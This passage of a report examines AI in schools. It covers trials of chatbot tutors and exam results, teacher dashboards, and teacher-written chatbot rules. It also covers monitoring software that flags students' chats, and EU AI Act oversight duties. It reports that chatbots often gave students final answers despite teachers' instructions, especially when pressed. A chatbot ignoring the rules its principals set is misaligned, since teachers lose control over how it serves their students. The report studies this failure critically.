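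The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of students who had none.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice, but their exam results did not differ significantly from the textbook group's. A teacher who judged by the practice work would have thought both chatbots were helping. She would also have thought weaker students were catching up, because both chatbots narrowed the spread of marks in practice. In the exam, the spread was about the same as without AI.

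Asking the students would not have corrected that impression. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high achievers were too optimistic.

Having adults present didn't help either. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, says that a teacher and another member of staff attended every session to keep students off other websites. The adults could presumably see that students were using the right program, but they had no easy way to tell whether a student was asking it to explain a step or to give the answer. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?"

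GPT Base answered that question correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues concluded that the poor exam results came less from its errors than from students using it as a "crutch" and skipping the thinking that practice requires. If so, more accurate models would not solve the problem. They would raise practice scores further, and a teacher could learn even less from the practice work about what her students could do alone.

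The closed-laptop exam revealed the problem within the same session, and a teacher can do something similar by ending the lesson with five short questions. At five seconds per answer, marking a class of 26 would take her about 11 minutes. She could use the scores to decide whose chat to read first, but she would have to read the chat to find out what had gone wrong.

### What later studies add

The Turkish experiment covered one subject at one school, and the harm it found from the plain chatbot does not occur in every setting. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher on another a week later.

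The benefit depended on what students did with the AI. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things, and they did better than the control group on both tests. About 9% of users mainly had it write for them. They handed in better essays on the day, but lost their advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation. Some students who mixed both kinds of use also handed in better essays and did learn, so a teacher could not tell from a good essay whether the student who wrote it had learned.

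*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, a US graduate school admission test, and found equivalent learning gains. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems with little guidance. But the study excluded sessions in which students showed low effort, answered too quickly or often switched to other browser tabs. That is reasonable for measuring what AI tutoring can achieve, but a classroom teacher can't exclude those students, and they are the ones she most needs to notice.

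*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The researchers did not assign students to use AI, so the study provides weaker evidence of causation than a randomised trial would, but it covers ordinary use over a much longer period than the four sessions in Turkey.

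Together, these results make it hard to defend either banning chatbots from lessons or assuming that a well-behaved class is learning. A teacher needs to know how each student is using the chatbot, and she can rarely find this out by glancing at screens as she walks past.

### Glasses, dashboards and summaries

Software can give a teacher a better view of her students, and an experiment from before LLMs reached classrooms had encouraging results. In 2018 Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven published an experiment with Lumilo, mixed-reality glasses that showed teachers symbols floating above students' heads as they practised algebra with tutoring software. The symbols marked students who were stuck, for example, or who were misusing the software's hints.

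The experiment involved 286 middle school students in 18 classes. Students learned more when their teacher had the symbols than when the teacher worked as usual or had glasses that offered only basic monitoring. The gap between students with more and less prior knowledge also narrowed. So a live display can improve learning, at least when it directs a teacher to the right student.

Lumilo relied on software that teaches students to solve equations. Such software can check each step against the rules of algebra, which gives good evidence of when a student is stuck. A display for chatbots lacks this advantage because a conversation about a paragraph on local sights has no fixed sequence of right steps, so a person or another AI has to interpret what the student typed.

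Teachers want such a display. Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Teach as Intended?*, interviewed 27 US middle school teachers at workshops in summer 2026. These teachers wanted to see who was ahead, who was behind and what each student understood. Rather than read every chat, they preferred a short summary that flagged students who needed attention. One warned that parents might object to a teacher "watching what my kid's doing at all times". Yoo, Jin and Kim (2025), in *How Do Teachers Create Pedagogical Chatbots?*, heard similar wishes from Korean teachers, whose existing tools made them open students' conversations one by one.

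Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, studied 16 teachers in Washington State who used a chatbot system in lessons with 878 students in spring 2025. A simple dashboard showed teachers whether each student had started or finished, when they were last active and how many messages they had sent. Teachers could open any conversation or get a summary of it with one click, and students could call their teacher into the chat by typing "@". In interviews, teachers said that simple signs of progress helped them decide quickly whom to visit, and that early lessons were hard to supervise without a dashboard or summaries.

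Those signs can be misleading, however. Liu and colleagues compared the level of thinking each teacher had asked for with the highest level a student reached in the chat. Less than 1% of conversations were clearly off-topic, but when teachers wanted students to reason and use evidence, 46% fell short. A student in one of these conversations could still appear on the dashboard as active, or even finished. A high message count could mean that a student was interested or stuck, since weaker students in the Korean classes exchanged more messages per sentence than stronger ones.

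A teacher could learn more from an AI-written summary. In *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard in which a second AI reads each finished chat and describes what the student was trying to do, what they found difficult and whether they relied too much on direct answers. The teacher doesn't see the chat itself, which protects the student's privacy.

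Six university instructors tried the dashboard for about half an hour, using 230 sessions from a past programming course. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 4.5 for usefulness, 4.67 for saving time and 4.0 for trustworthiness. They couldn't compare the summaries with the chats, so the trustworthiness rating reflects how plausible the summaries looked. One instructor asked for the option to inspect the details for students at risk. Without that option, a teacher who relies on the dashboard has to trust one AI's summary of a student's conversation with another AI.

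Students who tried the dashboard were generally happy to share the concepts they had asked about, but one wanted wrong hypotheses to stay private, and another did not want teachers to know how many questions they had asked. A teacher looking for struggling students would want to know both. A student who feels watched may also stop asking the chatbot questions that show they are struggling, and might not ask the teacher instead.

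Of the displays described here, only Lumilo has evidence of better learning. The newer studies measured what teachers wanted, what they thought of a tool or how students used it. A school could test a dashboard fairly cheaply. Before an unaided quiz, teachers would name the five students they expected to do worst, in some lessons with the dashboard and in others without it. If the dashboard works, they should name more of the students who go on to fail. (Alerts about self-harm and other dangers have a different purpose, and a school would have to test them separately.)

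### Writing the chatbot's rules in advance

A teacher can also exercise some control before the lesson by writing the instructions the chatbot will follow. Unlike monitoring, this work doesn't grow with the number of students. GPT Tutor needed solutions and common mistakes for 57 practice problems. At an assumed ten minutes per problem, writing them would take 9.5 hours, but any number of classes could use them, and teachers could reuse them the next year.

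Most teachers put less into their instructions than that. Liu and colleagues examined 94 sets written by teachers in their study. About 81% described the task in detail and 64% told the chatbot when the task was finished. Only 20% told it not to give direct answers, and 5% required students to try a problem before getting help. The teachers knew that the system already had a general instruction against direct answers, so some may have thought they didn't need to add one.

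Repeating the instruction seems to have helped. The chatbot gave a final answer in 16.2% of conversations without the teacher's own rule and in 7.7% with it. In a class of 26, that is a drop from about four conversations to two. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, since they usually came after a long series of hints. But students could also get answers by pressing for them. When they asked outright for an answer, the chatbot gave one in 26.1% of conversations, compared with 12.5% when they didn't.

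Conversations also came closer to the intended level of thinking when the instructions described what a finished task looked like. None of these comparisons was randomised, so teachers who wrote stricter rules may also have run their lessons differently. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model labelled the conversations, and its labels matched a human's on 87% of the most important judgments in a sample of 50 conversations.

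The problem persists with newer models. Riahi and colleagues interviewed teachers who had just spent about an hour building and testing chatbots for their own lessons, choosing from models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had another model rate the chatbots' replies. Each chatbot passed or failed on four criteria, based on the average rating of its replies.

| Criterion | Chatbots that passed, out of 27 |
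|---|---|
| Answered the message | 24 |
| Kept to the character and tone the teacher chose | 22 |
| Followed the teacher's rules | 19 |
| Served the teacher's stated purpose | 16 |

The last result may be too harsh, because a purpose such as helping students plan an experiment covers a whole conversation, and a single reply can hardly fulfil it. The result for rules is more worrying. Eight of the 27 chatbots failed when teachers tested them, and students who want the answer would probably push harder. One teacher gave two models the same instruction not to give the answer and found that "the one model gave the answer and the other didn't", so a teacher would have to repeat her checks after a change of model, as with bias tests.

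A few trial conversations aren't enough to show that a rule works. If a chatbot breaks a rule in 7.7% of conversations, a teacher who tries five has a 67% chance of seeing no failure. She would need 38 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yoo and colleagues found that none of their seven teachers tested systematically, though one tried her chatbot while playing a motivated student and then an unmotivated one. They also heard that some teachers review each other's chatbots. If ten teachers each tried four conversations with the same chatbot and pooled the results, they would have 40, which is more than the 38 needed.

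Even a rule that the chatbot follows may not suit every student. Withholding answers was part of the design that prevented worse exam results in Turkey. In the Korean classes, stronger students coped well with hints, but weaker ones often kept replying "I don't know" as lesson time ran out. The hints for the mathematics students in Turkey drew on a teacher's solution and a list of likely mistakes, which may explain some of the difference.

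The system that Liu and colleagues studied lets a teacher write separate instructions for different groups, so she could have it give beginners a worked example and the rest only hints. To put students in the right group, she has to know what they can do without the chatbot. A short unaided exercise before the first chatbot lesson would give her a starting point, and she would need to repeat it every few weeks as students improve.

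## Safety alerts from students' conversations with AI

A teacher who reads a few students' chats after each lesson could learn too late that another student is planning to hurt themselves, so many schools use software to look for danger. For *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed US teachers, parents and students for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. In the survey, 89% of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of parents knew that their child's school did.

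### From a conversation to a response

Gaggle is a monitoring company whose software covers about 6 million students in 1,500 US school districts. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, investigated its use in Vancouver, Washington, for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. An alert there develops in five steps:

1. A student types something on a school laptop, or on their own device while logged in to a school account. It may be a web search, an essay, a message to a friend or a conversation with a chatbot.
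2. An algorithm scans the text for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, at any hour of the day.
3. If it finds any, a Gaggle employee looks at a screenshot and decides whether the problem might be serious.
4. If so, Gaggle alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.
5. A counsellor or administrator decides whether to talk to the student, call the parents or do something else.

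Other vendors may skip the third step. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten reported using AI to flag students' activity, but only six reported having a team of people to review the flags. Without such a team, the first person to read an alert may be a school employee checking a phone late at night.

The classroom teacher has no fixed place in this process and may not know about it. When Durham Public Schools in North Carolina tried Gaggle in 2021, a teacher promised that an assignment about mental health would be confidential. Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private that a student had disclosed. A former student said that nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the software.

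A teacher could often resolve an alert faster than anyone else. For example, if she assigned an essay on sexual consent, she knows why a student is writing about it. A counsellor could ask her what the assignment was without showing her the student's text.

### What Securly counted

Securly, a competitor of Gaggle, has flagged students' web searches for years but only recently began flagging their conversations with AI. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of nearly 1.2 million interactions between students and AI in more than 1,300 districts from 1 December 2025 to 20 February 2026. Securly labelled about one in five as problematic, and about one in fifty as a red flag for violence, cyberbullying or self-harm.

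Most of the "problematic" interactions in the first figure were students trying to get out of work, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. When a student asks for something the district doesn't allow, the software "deflects" the request, for example by giving general information on a topic instead of an answer. Attempts to have AI do schoolwork made up 95% of the deflected requests, and games made up another 2%. Sexual content, firearms or hunting, gambling, drugs and hate each made up 1% or less.

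The more than 24,000 red flags included serious cases. One student wanted help writing an email to tell their mother that they had suicidal thoughts. Another asked an AI tool about suicide after a series of worrying web searches. Securly revealed both students' identities to their districts. But the published figures don't show how many of the other flags were serious, and a company that sells monitoring has an incentive to report a large number.

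Securly flagged 2% of AI interactions, compared with 0.4% of web searches. Students may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search engine, or the newer filter may be less accurate. Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, said it was too early to explain the difference. If the search filter were perfect and danger were equally common in searches and AI interactions, at least four out of five AI flags would be false alarms.

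### False alarms and missed cases

Vendors seldom publish how often their software raises false alarms, so outsiders depend on districts that keep count. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes records the Associated Press obtained from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

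Gaggle's reviewers had presumably already judged these alerts possibly serious. The count also depends on the officials' judgment, since an official who closed a case too quickly would have made a real problem look like a false alarm. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Nobody has a comparable count of missed cases, because a dangerous conversation that triggers no alert gives the school nothing to investigate. Some dangerous conversations are bound to be hard to detect. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) describes chat logs from Singapore schools in which a student asked a chatbot, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" The message doesn't mention self-harm, and it could come from a child in despair or from one who has just had an argument.

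A district could estimate the hit rate by planting test cases, just as a school could plant errors in AI feedback. Staff could type 50 scripted conversations into test accounts, some blunt and some indirect, after making sure that nobody would call the police. If 40 produced an alert, the hit rate for conversations like these would probably be between 67% and 89%.

Even a correct alert helps only if the school responds well. Owasso Public Schools in Oklahoma received nearly 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment. In 2024, a student at its high school died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Better detection would not have solved that problem, because those families had already told the school.

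### The load in a school of 1,000 students

About 10% of Vancouver's students were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. In a school of 1,000, that would be 100 students. If each triggered one alert and two-thirds of the alerts were nonissues, as in Lawrence, staff would handle 67 nonissues and 33 real concerns. If a nonissue took 20 minutes to close and a real concern took three hours, including a talk with the student, a call home and a referral, staff would spend about 22 hours a year on nonissues and 99 hours on real concerns. Over a 36-week school year, they would spend about 3.4 hours a week on alerts.

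One counsellor could probably manage this, but the workload varies between schools. At Vancouver's arts school, about one student in four triggered an alert. At that rate, and on the same assumptions, alerts from 1,000 students would take more than eight hours a week to handle.

Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, about as much as one extra counsellor. The district has roughly 22,000 students, so responding to the alerts would take about 2,660 hours a year, nearly the full-time work of two counsellors during the school year. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote a 2023 study of these systems, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that lack enough counsellors.

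Conversations with AI could add many more alerts, particularly if no vendor employee screens them first. The next table applies Securly's rate of one red flag per 50 interactions to the same school and assumes five minutes to read each flag.

| AI interactions per student per week on monitored accounts | Red flags per week | Reading time per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 5 | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
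| 10 | 200 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Most schools may not have reached even the first row of the table. Districts in Securly's data averaged about 920 interactions and 18 red flags each over nearly 12 weeks, though some may have switched on the monitoring partway through. The number of alerts will rise as students do more of their work with AI, even if they are in no more danger than before.

### Personal phones and private accounts

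These systems can flag only what students type on devices or accounts that the school monitors. Much of students' emotional use of AI happens elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how common emotional use is, partly because they ask different questions.

Laird and colleagues asked 1,030 high school students whether they or a friend had used AI in various ways, a question that gives higher figures than asking students only about themselves. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people aged 12 to 21 about their own use. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers children aged 9 to 17, and The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a survey of people aged 13 to 24.

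| Survey | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues | The student or a friend got mental health support from it | 42% |
| Laird and colleagues | The student or a friend used it as a friend or companion | 42% |
| Laird and colleagues | The student or a friend had a romantic relationship with it | 19% |
| Common Sense Media | Discussed feelings or personal problems with it (AI users only) | 37% |
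| McBain and colleagues | Sought advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| The Jed Foundation | Used generative AI for their mental health | 12% |

Two reports of what appears to be the same survey give different figures. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a mental health organisation. According to NPR, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The foundation's own preliminary summary gives lower figures, with nearly a third seeking advice on relationships or solving problems and just over a tenth talking to AI for company. NPR's figure may be higher because its category is broader. The students came from schools in the foundation's programmes, so they may not be typical.

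The survey found that students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts or attempts. Students who are already struggling may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI caused their problems. Either way, these are the students a school most needs to notice.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a press release about the study by McBain and colleagues, reports that the share of young people seeking mental health advice from chatbots rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* adds that 63.3% of these users had told nobody about it.

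In a school of 1,000, 19.2% would be 192 students. Laird and colleagues found that only 31% of students who chat with AI for personal reasons do so on a device, tool or software from their school. If the same share applies here, about 60 of the 192 would use something the school could monitor, and even a perfect filter would miss the other 132. Most of the 192 are presumably unhappy rather than in danger. But the filter would also miss most of those in danger, unless they were unusually willing to use school technology.

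Among teachers whose schools monitor students, 29% said the monitoring covered personal devices. Gaggle, for instance, scans what a student types on a personal device while logged in to a school account. Such monitoring would still miss a student using a private account on their own phone.

### Privacy and the willingness to confide

An alert may be the only way an adult finds out about a problem the student has told nobody about. In the Jed Foundation's survey of people aged 13 to 24, 65% of those who had turned to AI said it was because they had no one they trusted to confide in. A Vancouver counsellor said that families often don't know about a problem until the school calls. In the Highline district near Seattle, a student who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that a staff member would read the messages.

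Monitoring can also seriously harm students. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents that included names. The monitoring had potentially outed at least six students to school officials after they wrote about their sexuality or gender. In Tennessee, officers arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke to friends in a school chat. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that she was strip-searched and couldn't speak to them until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school hadn't used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

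A medical response can also be coercive. Officers in Polk County, Florida, said that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalisations may have saved lives, but the published figures don't include what happened to the students afterwards.

Students who know they are monitored may also stop confiding anything where the school can see it. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find a way round the software once they know it is flagging them. Nobody has measured how many do this, but even a modest shift could outweigh the gains from a better filter. In the school of 1,000, 60 students seek advice on school technology, and a filter set to flag all such requests,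 with a hit rate of 80%, would flag 48 of them. If the share using school technology fell from 31% to 20%, only 38 students would still be using it to seek advice, so even a perfect filter would flag fewer than 48.

No independent research shows that monitoring reduces student suicide or violence, which makes a narrow system easier to defend than a broad one. A narrow system would look only for signs of suicide risk, self-harm and serious threats. A trained person would read each flag and send it to a counsellor first, unless someone was in immediate danger. The school would also tell students what it monitors. Durham's school board went further and stopped using the monitoring software Gaggle in 2023, although most staff surveyed during the pilot had found it helpful.

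### What a teacher can notice without reading chats

A teacher can notice that a student has become withdrawn, seems exhausted or has stopped handing in work, but can't tell from these signs alone whether a chatbot is involved. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 16% of students said that they or someone they knew had used a chatbot so much for personal reasons that their studies suffered.

Loneliness is only a weak clue that a student is confiding in AI. Among AI users in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 45% of those who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of the rest. Dependence on AI for homework should be easier to spot, because teachers may see students struggle when they have to work without a chatbot. Of children who used AI for homework, 16% said they had trouble starting or finishing it without AI, and 28% of those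 who used it daily did. Such trouble doesn't mean that a student depends on AI emotionally.

EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students* reports a survey of 353 participants from US schools by Linewize, a company that sells digital safety products. In the survey, 45% of school leaders said they had observed students becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. A leader who knew of only one such student would count towards that figure, so it can't show how many students staff missed.

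Classmates may notice problems that the teacher misses. Khoo and colleagues interviewed two Singapore teachers who had used chatbots in science lessons. One found that inappropriate requests were far more common when students worked alone, and that in group work, classmates would alert the teacher. Students may be less willing to report their own experiences. Of the children in Common Sense Media's survey who said a chatbot had shown them something inappropriate, only 33% had told a trusted adult.

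In Tech & Learning's *Handling Student Personal Relationships With AI*, Kerry Gallagher, an assistant principal in Massachusetts, says she would ask a student who seems attached to a chatbot when they talk to it and what about, to find out what need it meets. The school could then involve the family or a counsellor. She warns that telling students the relationship isn't real may make them cling to it. This advice reflects one educator's experience, and no study reviewed here tested whether such questions help.

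If a student seems distressed, a teacher can tell the counsellor without first proving that AI is involved, and the counsellor can ask about chatbots along with everything else. The teacher is much less likely to notice a student who seems fine in class but discusses dangerous plans with a chatbot on their own phone at night. School software would probably miss that student too, so the first warning may have to come from a friend.

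## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and schools' capacity to meet it

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. It divides this duty between the "provider" that supplies a system, usually a vendor, and the "deployer" that uses it, usually a school. The duty doesn't apply yet, and when it does, it probably won't cover most of the classroom uses in the earlier cases.

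### Which school systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act, which Media & Learning (2026) reproduces, lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning students to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The second use could cover almost any software that judges students' work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow it to "summative" evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification. They exclude "formative" evaluation, which gives students feedback to help them improve. An AI grader is therefore high-risk if its marks count towards a final grade, even if it only proposes them for a teacher to approve.

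The table applies the draft to uses from the earlier cases. The "probably not" rows are less certain because the draft has no example that matches them exactly.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing marks that count | Yes | Affects the final grade |
| Commenting on practice work | No | Supports learning and sets no grade |
| Tutoring students in a lesson | No | Same reason |
| Showing teachers students' progress on a dashboard | No, unless it helps decide grades | Supports teaching |
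| Drafting a behaviour plan | Probably not | Not one of the four uses |
| Checking homework for AI writing | Probably not | The draft leaves out plagiarism checks on homework |
| Scanning chats for signs of danger | Probably not | Does not concern tests or grades |

The exclusion of tutors can be challenged. Annex III expressly includes systems that use learning outcomes "to steer the learning process", and an adaptive tutor does this when it picks the next exercise. The guidelines are also a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

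Even under the draft's interpretation, a product can become high-risk because of how a school uses it. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* describes, as an example, a learning assistant that gives students feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. If teachers use the report to help decide grades, the assistant is high-risk. A tool that recommends a placement and level of support for a child with special needs is also high-risk, so some software that drafts special education plans could be too.

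The Act also exempts some minor uses, such as calculating an average from marks a teacher has already given. The Commission's examples of exempt uses include a more doubtful one, in which a human supervisor who suspects a student of cheating in an online test asks an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The Commission treats this as improving completed human work. But the supervisor hasn't finished judging the student, and a report that wrongly confirms the suspicion could lead to an accusation. Du and colleagues found that a detection report can sway a teacher's judgment.

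The Act bans AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and human oversight doesn't make such a system lawful. For example, an EU school couldn't use cameras that infer boredom from students' faces, even if a teacher reviewed the results.

### What the software must allow

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's central rule on oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

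- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight. Being able to override or stop the system gives a person causal power, and understanding its limits is part of epistemic access. The vendor of an AI essay grader, for example, might have to tell teachers that the grader tends to undermark the strongest essays, and let them change a mark without asking the company.

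The rule on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Skitka's students still made many errors after learning about automation bias. Article 14 also doesn't mention anchoring, though anchoring probably explains more of the uncorrected error in the Greek experiment than the AI label does. A vendor could warn teachers about automation bias on every screen and still show them the AI's mark before they had formed their own view.

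Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. They argue that the causes of this bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a teacher might approve a wrong mark partly because the screen displays it in large type and partly because she has 149 more to check. The vendor controls the screen and the school controls her workload, so each can blame the other.

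Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Reviewers could have every ability the article lists and still miss most of an AI grader's errors. The Act sets a stricter procedure for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Outside certain policing and border uses, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A similar rule for marks would double the checking time, so a school might reasonably limit it to marks near the pass threshold.

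### Vendor, school and teacher

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *Deployer obligations*, from Austria's regulator RTR, explains that the provider builds the tools for oversight and the deployer chooses the people. The table shows how this works for an AI grader whose marks count and for a chatbot that only helps with homework.

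| | AI grader whose marks count | Homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Builds in the means of oversight, writes instructions and shows that the system meets the Act's requirements | Makes sure students know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| School | Assigns suitable people, monitors the system, keeps its logs and tells students that it is in use | Supports its staff's knowledge of AI |
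| Teacher | Reviews marks if the school assigns her to do so | Has no oversight duty under the Act |

The Act therefore places the duties for the grader on organisations, and the teacher's responsibilities come from her job. If she has reason to think the grader is putting students' rights at risk, for example by marking one group more harshly, she should tell the school. The school must then inform the vendor and the national authority, and stop using the grader.

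A public school must also assess the grader's likely effect on students' fundamental rights before first using it. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the assessment has to describe how human oversight will work and how people can complain. It doesn't have to include evidence that the oversight catches errors, so a school could meet the requirement by accurately describing a review that misses most of them.

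The school must keep the grader's logs for a period that suits their purpose, and for at least six months. A school that kept them for only six months could delete October's logs in April, before students received final grades in June. A student who then challenged the October mark might find no record of what the AI had proposed or whether the teacher had changed it. Schools would do better to keep the logs until the last date for appeals.

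For the homework chatbot, the school's main remaining duty is AI literacy under Article 4, which covers all AI systems. The article originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, now requires only that they "take measures to support" it, and states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level. EU lawmakers said the stricter version was a burden, especially on smaller organisations. A school could probably comply by offering a short course, even if its teachers still couldn't spot a chatbot's mistakes afterwards.

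A general-purpose chatbot could fit either example. Suppose a teacher pastes 26 essays into a chatbot and enters its marks in the gradebook. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on how its vendor presents it. If the vendor markets it for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude grading, the chatbot counts as high-risk and the vendor has the provider's duties. Excluding grading in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show a teacher marking essays with the chatbot.

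If the vendor really does exclude grading and the school adopts the chatbot for grading anyway, the school becomes the provider. It would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Hardly any school could manage this, so the rule in effect bans schools from using such chatbots for grading. But a school can obey the rule only if it knows what its teachers are doing, and a teacher with a private account can mark a whole class without leaving a trace in the school's systems.

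### Dates

None of the duties for high-risk AI systems in schools applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the weaker duty on AI literacy is already in force and that its enforcement began in August 2026.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the standards would help vendors understand concretely what effective oversight involves. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how AI providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

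Some graders will have longer to comply. If a vendor first sells a grader in November 2027, the duties won't apply to that model until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies in the meantime. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include those made for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A child who started secondary school in September 2026 could therefore spend four years there before the law required anyone to oversee the AI that marks their work.

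The reach of the exception for older systems depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors often replace the LLM inside a product, and Alexander found that two models can mark the same work more than 40 points apart. A change that large should count, even if the teacher's screen looks the same. If regulators treat it as routine maintenance, the exception could cover graders that have little in common with the ones first sold.

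### Competence, training and support

The surveys suggest that few schools could meet Article 26 if it applied today. In the OECD's TALIS 2024 survey, 36% of lower-secondary teachers across OECD countries had used AI in their work in the previous year. Among those who hadn't used it for teaching, three in four said they lacked the knowledge and skills to do so. Teachers were rating their own skills, and their ratings may not match how well they check AI. But a teacher who has never used an AI grader is unlikely to know where it fails.

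US schools are outside the Act, but American data on training are more detailed. RAND found that 48% of school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier, though a district could count towards that figure by holding one optional workshop. In the 2025 survey by Laird and colleagues, 48% of teachers had taken part in AI training from their school or district. Only 11% had been taught what to do if a student's use of AI seemed to be harming their wellbeing. The newer Gallup survey described earlier suggests that guidance on grading is also scarce.

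More training would help only if it taught teachers to catch AI errors. Many courses teach them to write prompts or plan lessons with a chatbot, which doesn't prepare them to notice that a plausible mark is three points too low. Skitka's lesson on automation bias had only a partial effect, and she didn't test it on teachers. The Greek team's registered training trial would test the relevant skill, but until it has results, schools are buying training without good evidence that it makes teachers better at checking AI output.

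Time is harder for schools to supply than training, and Article 26 doesn't mention it. "Necessary support" could include time, but the article also lets deployers organise their own resources. A teacher who reviews one piece of work a week from each of 150 students needs five hours. If her school sets aside only one hour, she has 24 seconds per piece, which is too short to read most essays.

A school with 40 such teachers would need 200 hours a week for proper checking, equivalent to five extra full-time staff. If the grader saves more time than that, teachers can use the saved time for checking. Otherwise, the school has to fund the extra hours, reduce the number of pieces that AI marks or let the checks become a formality. The last option requires no extra money and is the hardest for an outsider to notice, because the logs will still record a teacher's approval of every mark.

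### England and the United States

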